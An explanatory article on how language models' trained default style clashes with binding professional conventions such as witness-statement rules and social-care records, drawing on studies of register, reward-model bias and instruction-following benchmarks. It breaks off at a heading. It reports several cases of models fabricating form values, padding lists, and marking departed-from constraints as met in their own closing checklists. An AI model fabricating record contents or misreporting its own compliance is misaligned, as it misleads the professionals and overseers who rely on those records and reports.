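# Getting language models to follow binding professional writing conventions instead of their default style

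## Binding conventions and the default style of a language model

A binding convention is a rule about a document's form or wording that is set by an authority outside the conversation, such as a court, a regulator or a records policy. Breaking the rule can make the document unusable. Lawyers, clinicians and social workers routinely write under such rules. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draft the same documents in seconds, but the default style they learn in training often breaks the rules.

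In civil cases in England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 32* sets out the form of a witness statement: numbered paragraphs, dates in figures, the first person, the witness's own words if practicable, and a clear distinction between what the witness knows and what the witness believes or has heard from others. Rule 32.8 of the ministry's procedure rules makes that form compulsory. The court may refuse to admit a defective statement and may disallow the costs of preparing it, though a judge can still admit it. The law firm Kingsley Napley describes a 2022 case in which the court used a similar power, under a related set of rules for trial statements, to strike out a witness's comments on a meeting the witness had not attended. The US Supreme Court's *Memorandum to Those Intending to Prepare a Petition* (2026) sets more mechanical requirements: the text may not exceed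 9,000 words, somebody must sign a certificate of the word count, and the clerk will not accept body type in any size but 12-point.

A user's preference is weaker than a binding convention. Someone who asks for short paragraphs and gets long ones can put up with them or ask again, but neither a social worker nor the company that built the model can waive the council's template.

### What a professional specification contains

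A specification is the full set of binding conventions for one kind of document, usually a template plus written rules. Malaviya, Agrawal and colleagues, in *DOLOMITES*, collected something close to a catalogue of them. They recruited 266 people with formal education and at least three years' work in one of 25 fields, and asked each to describe two writing tasks from their own job as if teaching a novice. After filtering they had 519 tasks, from drafting a petition to listing radiotherapy regimens for a cancer patient. Every description has the same parts:

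- an objective, which states briefly what the task is for;
- a procedure, which walks a beginner through the steps;
- input sections, with titles and descriptions, for the information the writer starts from;
- output sections, in the same form, for what the writer has to produce;
- notes on good practice, common mistakes and missing context.

The researchers then gave eleven models, none newer than 2024, the description and an example input, and asked for the output sections. The models produced most of the required sections, from 74% for the weakest model to 95.7% for the best. When Malaviya and colleagues read the worst-rated outputs of three strong models, they found too little technical detail, filler and needless definitions, and sections that should have covered several items but left some out.

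Most of these tasks have looser requirements than a court form, and nobody will reject a lesson plan over a missing heading. But the collection shows that a specification covers procedure and content as well as layout, and layout is the easiest of the three for models.

### How a model writes when nobody has told it how

Register is the variety of language suited to a situation. Pleadings, clinical notes and chat replies each have their own. A model's default register is the way it writes when it has no instructions about style, and it results from how the model generates text.

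*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it, though strictly it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "so long and thanks for", the model in the book's example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and less to anything else. The program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next position. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a visit record. Unless an engineer adds a step that checks rules such as a word limit or a list of headings, a rule affects the output only by shifting the probabilities.

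Training sets those probabilities in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, then trains it on instructions paired with the desired responses, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. In preference training, people or another model choose between two responses to the same instruction, and the training raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the other. Jurafsky and Martin add a last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with a clear right answer, such as mathematics.

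Preference training shapes much of the default register, which does not suit a witness statement. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* describes the resulting replies as direct, conversational, concise and formatted in Markdown, a notation for headings, bullets and bold. Its sample reply to a request for help with a talk opens with "Absolutely" and then gives a numbered outline. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes its intended default style as warm, empathetic and helpful.

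People usually change a model's style through the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts to write. The developer of an application writes the system prompt, which stays in place for the whole conversation, and the user types or pastes in the user prompt. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that states how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users by authority, and treats tone and style as defaults, a "best guess" for when nobody has stated a preference. Such defaults should be easy to override. An earlier version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who lifts the guideline against swearing by asking for a realistic pirate.

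In theory, then, a binding convention should easily override the default register, but the court or council that sets it is not one of the three parties. The model gets the rule only if training happened to include it or if a developer or user writes it into a prompt, where it looks just like a preference.

### An invented example: the visit record

Imagine a council that requires a record of every home visit by a social worker. The council and its eight rules are invented.

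| Rule | Who can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Five headings in fixed order: Visit details, Observations, Views of the person, Assessment and risk level, Actions agreed | A short program | Text under the wrong heading |
| 2. Dates as DD/MM/YYYY | A short program | Day and month the wrong way round |
| 3. Risk level is Low, Medium or High | A short program | A level that does not fit the case |
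| 4. At most 600 words | A short program | Padding, or facts cut to save space |
| 5. No bullets or bold in the narrative | A short program | Very little |
| 6. The person's own words, quoted and attributed | A model judge with the worker's notes | Words the worker took down wrongly |
| 7. Observation kept apart from opinion | Only a professional, in hard cases | Disagreement between professionals |
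| 8. "No information recorded" in any empty field, including risk level | A program for the wording, a model judge for whether the notes held anything | Facts the worker knew and never noted |

Real guidance has the same elements. Under Wakefield Council's *Recording and Keeping Records*, staff use the right electronic template and, wherever possible, the person's own words. Lincolnshire County Council's *Recording and Keeping Records* separates first-hand information from what third parties supplied, and Camden Council's *Case Recording* calls for fact and opinion to be clearly indicated. Under Leeds City Council's *Recording standards for care*, somebody with no prior knowledge of the case should be able to read the record and have no questions left, a test that no program could run.

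A model judge is a language model that decides whether a document satisfies a rule. It can sort the easy cases under rule 7, such as "Four letters lay unopened" (an observation) and "she is neglecting herself" (an opinion). "She looked unkempt" could be either, so the agency needs a person to decide. Model judges are also lenient. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested how models keep to the constraints of a research brief, and could write program checks for only 104 of the 234 constraints. Of the 486 items rated by both people and a model judge, people flagged 61 as stretched or broken and the judge flagged 26.

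Now suppose the notes of a social worker, Ruth Lane, read: "Ada Okafor, home visit 3 Nov 2026. Kitchen clean, 4 letters unopened on mat. 'I don't want anybody else coming in.' Seemed low to me." They give no risk level and no actions. Asked simply to write this up, a model in its default register might produce the following (also invented):

> **Visit Summary: Ada Okafor (November 3, 2026)**
>
> Overall, Ada appears to be managing well at home, though there are some signs of low mood and isolation.
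>
> - **Home environment:** Clean kitchen; unopened post suggests difficulty with correspondence
> - **Preferences:** Would rather not have additional visitors
> - **Risk level:** Low to moderate
> - **Next steps:** Monitor mood and consider a befriending service

A compliant record is plainer:

> Visit details
>
> 03/11/2026. Home visit to Ada Okafor by Ruth Lane, social worker.
>
> Observations
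>
> The kitchen was clean. Four unopened letters lay on the mat.
>
> Views of the person
>
> Ada Okafor said: "I don't want anybody else coming in."
>
> Assessment and risk level
>
> In Ruth Lane's opinion, Ada Okafor seemed low. Risk level: No information recorded.
>
> Actions agreed
>
> No information recorded.

The default version stays within the word limit but breaks every other convention. The risk level and the befriending service, which have no basis in the notes, are more serious problems than the headings and bullets, which a colleague could fix in a minute.

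Results improve a good deal when the prompt includes the format. In *Empowering Social Service with AI*, Tan, Soh and colleagues (2025) had 24 practitioners try a GPT-4 tool on their own anonymised case files in 2024. The tool followed fixed agency formats well enough that some staff would copy and paste the result. Two of those staff also found flaws. One got a report that was too long, and the other found that the tool had misread a client's nickname. Both were willing to correct the flaws by hand.

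### Three kinds of failure

Sometimes a rule, such as a council's own list of risk levels, is in neither the prompt nor the training text, and the model cannot guess it. Stating the rule in the prompt may be enough to fix this. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested two models on questions that the reference material they were given covered only in part. With no instruction on how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding one sentence of instruction, close to what rule 8 requires, cut those rates to 0% and 6%. A small drawback was that the Llama model then also withheld answers on 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

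A model can also know a rule and fail to apply it, in which case repeating the rule may not help. Kruthof gave seven models research briefs with five to eight hard constraints each, then pressed them over several turns with requests such as "Make it more novel". When asked to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation, the models were 97.3% accurate, yet many of their proposals had drifted from the brief. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of runs with a correct restatement but at least one constraint stretched or broken ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. About nine in ten of these runs stretched a constraint rather than flatly breaking it. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. The levels therefore depend heavily on the judge, but adherence fell under pressure with either judge. The models' own closing checklists did not work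 as a safeguard. In the 229 cases where a checklist included a constraint the model had departed from, the model marked it as met 223 times and never flagged the departure.

The same gap can appear within a single reply. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a case in which a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was asked for two poems totaling at least 300 words. The model considered the length requirement in its reasoning, then broke it in its answer. The case is an illustration, with no estimate of how common this is. A model can also follow restrictions that it reports poorly. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on recipes with ingredient restrictions made a model worse at reporting the restrictions, even where it complied with them. Asking a model to recite a specification is therefore a poor test of whether the model will follow it.

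A care agency should worry most when a model follows a rule at the expense of accuracy, because the document then looks right. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked thirteen models questions that the input could not answer, such as how people had reacted to a post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials when it answered in free prose, but in all 40 trials when it had to complete a form whose required sentiment field accepted only values from a fixed list. When it filled in support tickets for calls that had not been transcribed, it made up the customer's sentiment in all 20 trials but never the customer's words, because a free-text field let it write that no quotation was available.

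Rule 3 creates such a closed list, and rule 8 provides a way out that works for some models. When Usman allowed "insufficient evidence" as a value, GPT-5.5 used it every time, but all nine open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) still fabricated in 60% to 100% of trials. When the form had no such option, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to complete it in all 40 trials, which is honest but leaves the agency with no record.

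Minimum counts cause similar problems. In *Padding to k* (2026), open-weight models extracted lists from documents. When given a minimum above the true number of items, they padded about 35% of the lists they had gotten exactly right with no count specified. Much of the padding was real text from the document, so checking against the source catches only some of it. *SciMIF* (2026) found a milder effect in GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, which generally answered scientific questions less accurately when the questions included extra requirements for the output.

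### Two ways to count compliance

A constraint is a rule that an output either satisfies or breaks. Checking *n* documents against *m* constraints takes *n* × *m* checks. Per-rule compliance is the share of these checks that pass, and whole-document compliance is the share of documents that pass all *m* of their checks.

Per-rule and whole-document compliance can differ widely. Suppose 100 visit records are checked against eight rules, and 40 of the 800 checks fail. Per-rule compliance is 95%. Whole-document compliance is 60% if the failures fall in 40 different records, but 95% if five records break all eight rules. The gap usually widens as a specification gains rules. For binding conventions, whole-document compliance is normally the figure to ask for, because one breach can be enough for rejection, as when a clerk turns away a petition over its type size. An invented risk level lowers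 neither figure unless a rule, such as rule 8, forbids it and the checker has the notes to compare with the record.

Kruthof reports both per-rule and whole-document compliance for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the Opus judge scored each constraint separately, it marked 6.2% as stretched or broken, so per-rule compliance was about 94%. When the same judge model scored whole proposals, it found 75% non-compliant, so whole-document compliance was about 25%. The difference between the two measures explains only part of this gap, because each brief had at most eight constraints and a 6.2% breach rate could therefore affect no more than half the proposals. The rest of the gap comes from the judge model applying a stricter standard to whole proposals than to their parts.

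## Where the default style comes from

In the invented visit record, the model's default version changed Ada Okafor's words, "I don't want anybody else coming in", to "Would rather not have additional visitors". This keeps roughly the same meaning but changes the register. Linguists have a method for measuring such changes, and since 2024 several groups have used it to work out how the default register differs from human writing and which stage of training causes the difference.

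### Measuring register by counting grammar

The method, multi-dimensional analysis, comes from the linguist Douglas Biber, who in 1988 counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary in texts from 23 registers. The features include contractions, past-tense verbs and nominalizations, which are nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development". Biber then used factor analysis, a statistical technique, to find groups of features that rise and fall together from text to text. This gave him six main dimensions, each running between two opposite ways of writing.

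Biber's Dimension 1 runs from involved language, as in a chat between friends, to informational language, as in an encyclopedia entry. Each feature has a loading, a weight for how closely it goes with the dimension. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) lists Biber's loadings. Contractions (0.90) pull a text toward the involved end, as do present-tense verbs, first-person pronouns, "not" and indefinite pronouns such as "anybody". Nouns (−0.80) and prepositions (−0.54) pull it toward the informational end, as do long words and adjectives placed before a noun.

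To score a text, a program measures the rate of each feature, converts it to standard deviations above or below the average, multiplies that number by the feature's loading, and adds up the results. If a text has nouns and prepositions one standard deviation above average, contractions one standard deviation below, and everything else average, its score is (−0.80 × 1) + (−0.54 × 1) + (0.90 × −1) = −2.24, so it leans informational.

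Okafor's seven words contain a contraction, a first-person pronoun, a present-tense verb, "not" and an indefinite pronoun, all of which count as involved features. Of these, the paraphrase keeps only "not", and it adds "additional" and "visitors", which count as informational. A single sentence is too short to score reliably, because the rates become stable only in texts of about 400 words or more. Many visit records are shorter than that, so the method is better suited to studying a model's habits across hundreds of documents than to checking one.

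A low score on Dimension 1 is appropriate for the many professional documents that belong at the informational end, but it is a problem for documents that need the other end, such as a witness statement.

### What the counts find in models

Most later work builds on a comparison in *Do LLMs write like humans?* by Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024). They took thousands of human texts, from academic articles to television scripts, gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each, and asked for 500 more in the same style. For the 8,290 texts that every model had continued usably, they then compared the models' continuations with what the human had written next.

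Four of the six models were versions of Meta's Llama 3, two of them base models (fresh from pretraining) and two instruction-tuned. The tuned Llamas and OpenAI's GPT-4o models used present participial clauses, as in "The worker left at noon, noting a clean kitchen", at two to five times the human rate, and nominalizations at one and a half to two times. The base Llamas stayed much closer to human rates. A simple classifier using Biber's features could tell base Llama text from human text about 75% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the tuned models. Model size made little difference. GPT-4o used passives with no stated agent about half as often as people did, so the tuned style is not simply formal writing. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's outputs.

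A year later, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, extended the test to 16 models and to Czech. They also had models continue the first 500 words of human texts. Because human style shifts within a text too, the researchers divided each model's average shift on each dimension by the standard error of the difference between the two halves of the human originals. They then combined the dimensions into a single distance. In English, the best score came from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, whose continuations differed from the second half of a text about as much as the human first half did. The models did much worse in Czech. The best, Claude 3 Opus, had a distance near 40, which the worst models in English only slightly exceeded, and no base model wrote usable Czech.

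Most of the models erred in the same directions in English, which Milička and colleagues take as evidence of a common influence on model style. The models' texts shifted toward the informational end of Dimension 1 and, more strongly, toward the explicit-reference end of Dimension 3, which is marked by relative clauses and nominalizations, while adverbs of time and place mark the opposite end. Scores on Dimension 2, which measures storytelling, changed little on average.

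The results by genre are somewhat reassuring for professional documents. Between the text-completion and chat versions of GPT-3.5, the shifts on the first two dimensions were mostly in fiction, while news and academic texts changed little. However, the completion version had also gone through preference training, so this comparison probably understates the effect of tuning.

In the same study, GPT-3.5 with the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in 2023 wrote more like the GPT-4 models than like GPT-3.5 with a one-paragraph prompt. Some of what people experience as a model's default style therefore comes from a system prompt they never see rather than from training.

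Nieth and colleagues object to the continuation test because a model that has just read 500 words of a register only has to continue the pattern, which is what pretraining teaches. An agency drafting a record usually has notes and a description of the document instead. Nieth and colleagues therefore described the situation and left the model to infer the register. For a conversation, the prompt gave the speakers' ages, jobs and topics. For a research paper, it gave the title and abstract. They tested seven tuned open-weight models on five registers (conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, short stories and news), using 600 texts per register.

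Maximum mean discrepancy turns each text into a list of 67 feature rates and computes how similar any two lists are. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity among human texts, plus the average among model texts, minus twice the average between a human text and a model text. If the two collections have the same distribution, the result is zero apart from sampling error. For two samples of human writing, it was below about 0.0025 in each of the five registers. All seven models were further from human writing than that in every register, and conversation was much harder for them than how-to articles. Qwen models were closest to human writing for conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B was closest for academic writing and how-to articles. Because the ranking changed with the register, a good score on one kind of document is weak evidence about another.

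Adding human examples to the prompt helped unevenly. Llama 3.1 8B improved greatly on stories and news, but on conversation it did better with one example than with two or three. Most other gains were small, and no model reached the human range with up to three examples. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) similarly found that prompting only slightly reduced some of the differences.

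The two studies seem to disagree about whether related models have similar styles. Nieth and colleagues found that models of one family cluster together even when they differ greatly in size, while Milička and colleagues found that models from one company usually do not. The most likely explanation is that a family in the first study mostly means models of one generation built by the same method, such as the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen 3, whereas the second study compares several generations of a company's models. If that is right, a council that has tuned its prompts to one model should test them again when the supplier replaces it.

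Several of these habits matter for binding conventions. In the comparison by Nieth and colleagues, the models nearly always used the past tense less than people did, which is awkward in a record of past events. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with a model had 50% fewer pronouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. Even when asked for only minimal edits, models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. A solicitor who asks a model to tidy a witness statement could lose some of the first-person wording that *Practice Direction 32* requires.

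Models also wrote longer peer reviews than people did. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), human reviews of research papers averaged 155 words, and the averages for twelve models ran from 194 to 516. Finally, the models' writing tends to vary less than people's. Nieth and colleagues found this in four of their five registers. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 880,000 texts in which Zhivar Sourati and colleagues found that language models make writing styles more alike without changing the overall meaning. This uniformity doesn't help an agency that wants every record to look the same, because the style isn't the agency's own.

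### How preference training installs a style

Nobody needs to decide that a model should write in bulleted lists. A mild taste among the people or models that judge responses is enough, and it works its way into the model in steps:

1. Raters tend to choose the longer of two responses. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, looked at about 50,000 choices by users of a public comparison site, and the chosen responses averaged 192 words against 160 for the rejected ones. In a dataset where GPT-4 did the choosing, the averages were 325 and 239.
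2. The developer trains a reward model, which gives each response a score, to predict those choices. In the usual formula, the probability that response A beats response B is σ(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>), where r is the score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. If the winners contain bold text more often than the losers, awarding points for bold improves the predictions, whatever the raters' real reasons were.
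3. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high scorers more probable. Adding bold or another list is easier than reasoning better, so the model picks up the formatting.
4. In online training the model then writes a fresh batch, already more heavily formatted, and the cycle repeats.

Zhang and colleagues tested most of this chain. For each kind of formatting, they first built 200 pairs of responses that differed only in whether they used it. An unbiased judge would choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo picked the bold version 89.5% of the time and the list version about 76%, and several open reward models were at least as biased toward bold.

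The paper also showed that a small amount of biased data can teach a reward model to prefer a format. A reward model trained on data with all the lists filtered out favored the list version in 51% of pairs, which is about neutral. Adding a set of list-favoring pairs equal to 0.7% of the data raised that to 77.5%. Adding the same proportion of bold-favoring pairs raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Llama 3 8B used bold and lists more often after training with these reward models, even the one trained on filtered data, so filtering did not solve the problem. One round of online training on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as offline training on 60,000.

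The raters were judging chat replies, where readers may well find a list easier to use, so their taste wasn't necessarily a mistake. But training also applies that taste to kinds of documents they never saw.

### How far debiasing works

One remedy is to correct the reward model. When Zhang and colleagues deleted every response that contained bold or a list, they lost 57% of their training pairs and the reward model became worse at judging responses. Training it to give separate scores for quality and formatting worked better. They added a penalty whenever the quality score correlated with the amount of bold or the number of list items. This reduced the preference for bold from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy on a standard benchmark.

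By 2026 developers had tried to remove length bias from the leading reward models, and some had overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise right answer and a long-winded right answer. An older model rewarded long answers. Several newer ones penalized them so much that a short wrong answer could outscore a long right one. Fein and colleagues then calculated the difference between a reward model's average activations on long answers and on concise ones, and subtracted it. In the older model the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 on a separate benchmark, and average benchmark accuracy across the five models dropped by less than a point.

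All five reward models also gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations were weak on average, around 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. The researchers class this among the biases that a simple subtraction does not fix. A reward model with this bias could pass one model's style on to another without anyone having chosen it.

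They also found a bias against expressing uncertainty, which may matter more than length for a careful record. When the right answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Subtracting an "uncertainty direction" reduced this bias. The study did not test case notes, but training against such a reward model could plausibly discourage a language model from writing "No information recorded" or from distinguishing what a witness knows from what the witness only believes.

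Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested a more targeted method in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They found the neurons whose activity best tracked five surface features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks, and fixed those neurons at their median values, changing under 2% of the network. The gains were modest. On pairs where the shorter response was better, one reward model's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 78.0%, while a crude length penalty raised it to 85.1%. However, the penalty lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.5% on pairs where the longer response was better, a drop the neuron edit avoided.

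After training with an unedited reward model, Llama 3 8B's answers were 11% longer than before. With the edited one they were 12% longer, although a GPT-4 judge liked them better. The length penalty made them 20% shorter. So a reward model can become less biased about length by one measure without making the language model trained on it any less wordy. Even a perfectly neutral reward model would only remove the pressure toward long answers, and would not teach a model to stop at 600 words.

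### "Must", "should" and "have to"

Words of obligation deserve separate treatment because in rules, orders and care plans they can decide who has a duty. Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, counted "must", "should", "have to", "need to" and a few similar forms in human and model writing. The models used them less in every comparison:

| Kind of text | Models, per 10,000 words | People, per 10,000 words |
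|---|---|---|
| Narrative non-fiction | 9.9 | 13.5 |
| Questions and answers | 21.8 | 29.2 |
| Short fiction | 7.6 | 25.7 |
| School essays | 25.3 | 52.9 |

The shortfall varied by word. Averaged over the non-fiction and question-and-answer texts, models used "have to" 1.7 times per 10,000 words, compared with 5.3 for people, and "should" 4.6 times, compared with 6.1. They used "must" more often than people did, at 3.4 times compared with 2.5. In fiction, however, both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used "must" less than human writers did. In a further set of replies to requests for personal advice and moral judgment, all eleven models used obligation words overall much less often than people did.

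The study by Hart and colleagues does not show that a model asked to summarize a court order will change "must" to "should", or the reverse. They did not study professional legal or medical writing, and their list leaves out "shall", which legal drafters often use. They also counted words over whole collections of text and did not track individual duties from a source into a draft. Some of the words they counted did not express duties, as in "she must have left".

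It does suggest that a model's choice among these words follows its own patterns, which shift with the genre. In ordinary prose, "the carer needs to record each dose" is a fair paraphrase of "the carer must record each dose". In a policy that reserves "must" for duties and "should" for recommendations, the paraphrase leaves the reader unsure whether recording each dose is a duty or a recommendation. A drafter working under such a policy should compare every word of obligation with the source. A program can find these words, but a person has to judge whether each one has the right force.

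### Training data or preference training?

The default register has two broad explanations. One is that models pick it up from the text they are trained on, which includes web pages, books and reference works but relatively little everyday talk. The other is that models can write in many registers at first, and the later stages of training narrow that range.

For words of obligation, Hart and colleagues lean toward formal training text over preference training as the explanation, though they expect both to matter. They argue mainly that models from independent developers show the same gap, and that those developers all train on formal written text. But the developers also share methods of preference training, and quite possibly raters with similar tastes, so the pattern fits either explanation. The researchers did not test base models, which would be the most direct way to separate the two.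 One of their checks also went against the simple version of the training-text explanation. If models copy the norms of published prose, they should come closest to human rates on the words that have become more common in books since 1960. For the seven positive forms, the correlation was weakly negative (−0.31), although seven is too few to settle much.

Comparisons of base and tuned versions of the same model favor the second explanation. The two versions of Llama 3 share their pretraining, so pretraining text alone cannot explain why the tuned one uses so many more participial clauses and nominalizations. Training data still explains part of the gap. The base models did not imitate human writing perfectly, and the much poorer results in Czech presumably reflect how little Czech their training data contained.

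The comparison has two weaknesses. Base models are trained to continue text, so a continuation test favors them. "Tuned" also covers several stages of training. Llama 3.1 went through both supervised fine-tuning on model answers and preference training, and either could have changed its grammar. The evidence that preference training affects length, bold and lists is much stronger, because the formatting changed when Zhang and colleagues changed the reward data. No comparable experiment cited here covers nominalizations or participial clauses.

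The remedy depends on why a model doesn't use a register. If the register was missing from the training text, as informal Czech may largely have been, the model has little to draw on and needs new examples. If later training has only made the register less likely, a prompt or some further fine-tuning may bring it back, though even a habit as small as using em dashes can be hard to change with a prompt.

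To settle the matter for grammar, researchers would need to measure one model after each stage of its training. Outsiders cannot do this with GPT or Claude because their developers do not publish the intermediate versions. Nieth and colleagues suggest starting with Apertus, a fully open model. Apertus was closer to human writing than Llama 3.3 in four of their five registers, and it was trained on about 4 million instruction examples, compared with 10 million or more for Llama. This fits the idea that more tuning strengthens the default style, but it is weak evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

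## Instructions that contradict a trained habit

Since 2025, several groups have told models to do the opposite of what they were trained to do, to test how far an instruction can undo a trained habit. The results depend a good deal on the habit. Most models drop bullet points on request, but many still pick an answer when every option is wrong.

### Eight habits in reverse

Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*, looked at the sample answers that people write for supervised fine-tuning, listed the conventions those answers follow, and reversed them. (IFEval is an older test of ordinary instructions.) Experts wrote the first questions, language models produced many more like them, and people reviewed the results. The final set has 1,012 questions in 23 subjects, half in English and half in Chinese. These are some of the English scores, in percent:

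| Type of instruction | Example | GPT-5 (high reasoning) | Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | Qwen3-235B (thinking) | Qwen3-235B (non-thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | A multiple-choice sum with no right option | 60.0 | 29.6 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
| Deliberate textual flaws | Three sentences with one, two and three typos | 83.7 | 83.7 | 56.6 | 35.7 |
| Code without comments | A database command with no explanation | 83.7 | 80.1 | 79.7 | 85.4 |
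| Counter-conventional formatting | Ten pieces of advice with no list or paragraph breaks | 72.7 | 47.5 | 57.9 | 21.7 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | Ten easy questions, only five to get right | 75.3 | 90.3 | 58.4 | 21.9 |
| Instructional induction | A familiar puzzle that asks something simpler | 64.9 | 61.9 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| Instructions changed midway | Several questions withdrawn and one kept | 78.4 | 61.1 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
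| Counterfactual answering | An answer from a passage containing a false fact | 76.5 | 85.2 | 68.5 | 51.9 |
| Overall | | 73.7 | 67.2 | 54.2 | 40.3 |

A model judge did the scoring. At first it agreed with human experts 88% of the time. The researchers then chose the best judge model for each type of question and rewrote its prompts, which raised agreement to 98%.

The paper does not claim that anybody needs these instructions in practice. It compares them to the questions in an IQ test, which people rarely meet in daily life. Some do resemble professional work. Writing a witness statement is much like counterfactual answering, because the model has to report what the witness said even if it contradicts what the model learned in training. Others, such as an instruction to put three typos in the third sentence, have no use in a court document.

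The formatting prompts are also stricter than most templates. In one, Claude 4 Opus had to write a travel plan with no list and no "segmented form". It avoided the list but wrote in paragraphs, which counted as a failure. In another, GPT-OSS-120B had to describe 23 foods and "strictly avoid using bullet point format". It produced a numbered list, which also counted as a failure, though one could argue that numbers aren't bullet points. A council that wants no lists of any kind should probably say so.

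The formatting scores may be mislabeled. The paper's table of question counts lists 41 English questions on formatting and 99 on uncommented code. But GPT-5's overall score of 73.7% works out only if the formatting score covers 99 questions, so the two labels must be swapped in one of the tables. If the mistake is in the score table, the real formatting scores are in the row above, where all four models did well. The sample prompts suggest this, because the formatting prompts are short and so are the questions in the group of 41. However, the paper's worked errors suggest the mistake is in the table of counts, because they include a formatting failure by each of three models and none involving code.

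### Why thinking helps, and where it does not

A thinking model writes out some reasoning before its answer. The overall scores for Qwen3-235B suggest that this helps, but its thinking and non-thinking versions were trained differently. Doubao-Seed-1.6 gives a cleaner comparison because the same model can run with thinking on or off, and it also did best with thinking on. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning leaves a preference for common instructions, which reflection can correct. The first few tokens of a non-thinking model's answer probably determine much of its format. Once the model has written "1.", a list is by far the most probable continuation. A thinking model can restate the ban on lists first, which puts the rule right next to the answer.

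Thinking had the opposite effect on question correction, where the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 5.9%, compared with 34.8% for the non-thinking version. An answer from Claude 4 Opus shows how this can happen. It correctly worked out that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, noticed that 75 was not among the options, and chose 45 as "a reasonable middle value". Rule 8 of the invented visit record is meant to solve this problem of a closed list that lacks the right answer, which careful reasoning alone does not remove.

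The models could usually produce a compliant answer, but it was less probable than their habitual one. When the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question and kept the best, four of the five models they tried approached or passed 90%. For a rule that a program can check, an agency can therefore generate several drafts and keep one that passes.

### The formatting habits of newer models

Newer models have since replaced all of these. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of 2026 models, and it improves on the earlier design by first checking each model's habits. This matters because a ban on bullet points tests a habit only if the model would have used bullet points. Gao and colleagues asked each of ten models 910 questions with no formatting instructions and recorded how it formatted its answers. They then sent 5,000 versions of the questions, each with three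 formatting rules. A rule counted as opposing a model's habit if it banned something in that model's first answer or required something missing from it.

Kimi K3 followed all three rules in 82.8% of its answers, GPT-5.6 Sol in 82.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 60.1%. The researchers also checked whether a change of habit held every time a rule appeared, when it was combined with different other rules. For single habits, rates ranged from 54.8% to 80.2%. For sets of three habits, the best model reached 50.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 22.0%. These figures are probably lower than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers discarded the instructions that models followed most easily.

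Qwen3.6-27B was tested on each rule separately to see how much of the difficulty comes from habit. It followed 86.8% of the rules that opposed its habits and 91.3% of the rest. The gap is modest for one rule but would widen with several. If failures were independent, the model would follow three rules at once in about 65% of answers when all three opposed its habits, and in about 76% when none did.

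*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect in coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands over many steps. Twelve models worked on 60 tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules. To identify the rules that opposed the models' default behavior, the researchers ran tasks with the rule left out and observed what the models did. They labeled the remaining rules by hand. All twelve models scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on rules that opposed the default than they did overall. Since those rules account for about half of the verdicts, the gap between them and the other rules is roughly twice as large, or about 12 points on average.

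A model judge took part in 87% of the verdicts, and a different judge agreed with it only 62% of the time, so the exact levels are unreliable. The direction is reliable because the average shortfall was 13.1 points where programs alone decided.

A vendor's compliance figure can overstate how well a model follows instructions. If half the rules in a template describe what the model does anyway, meeting those rules raises the score but is not evidence that the model followed them.

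### Markdown goes, em dashes sometimes stay

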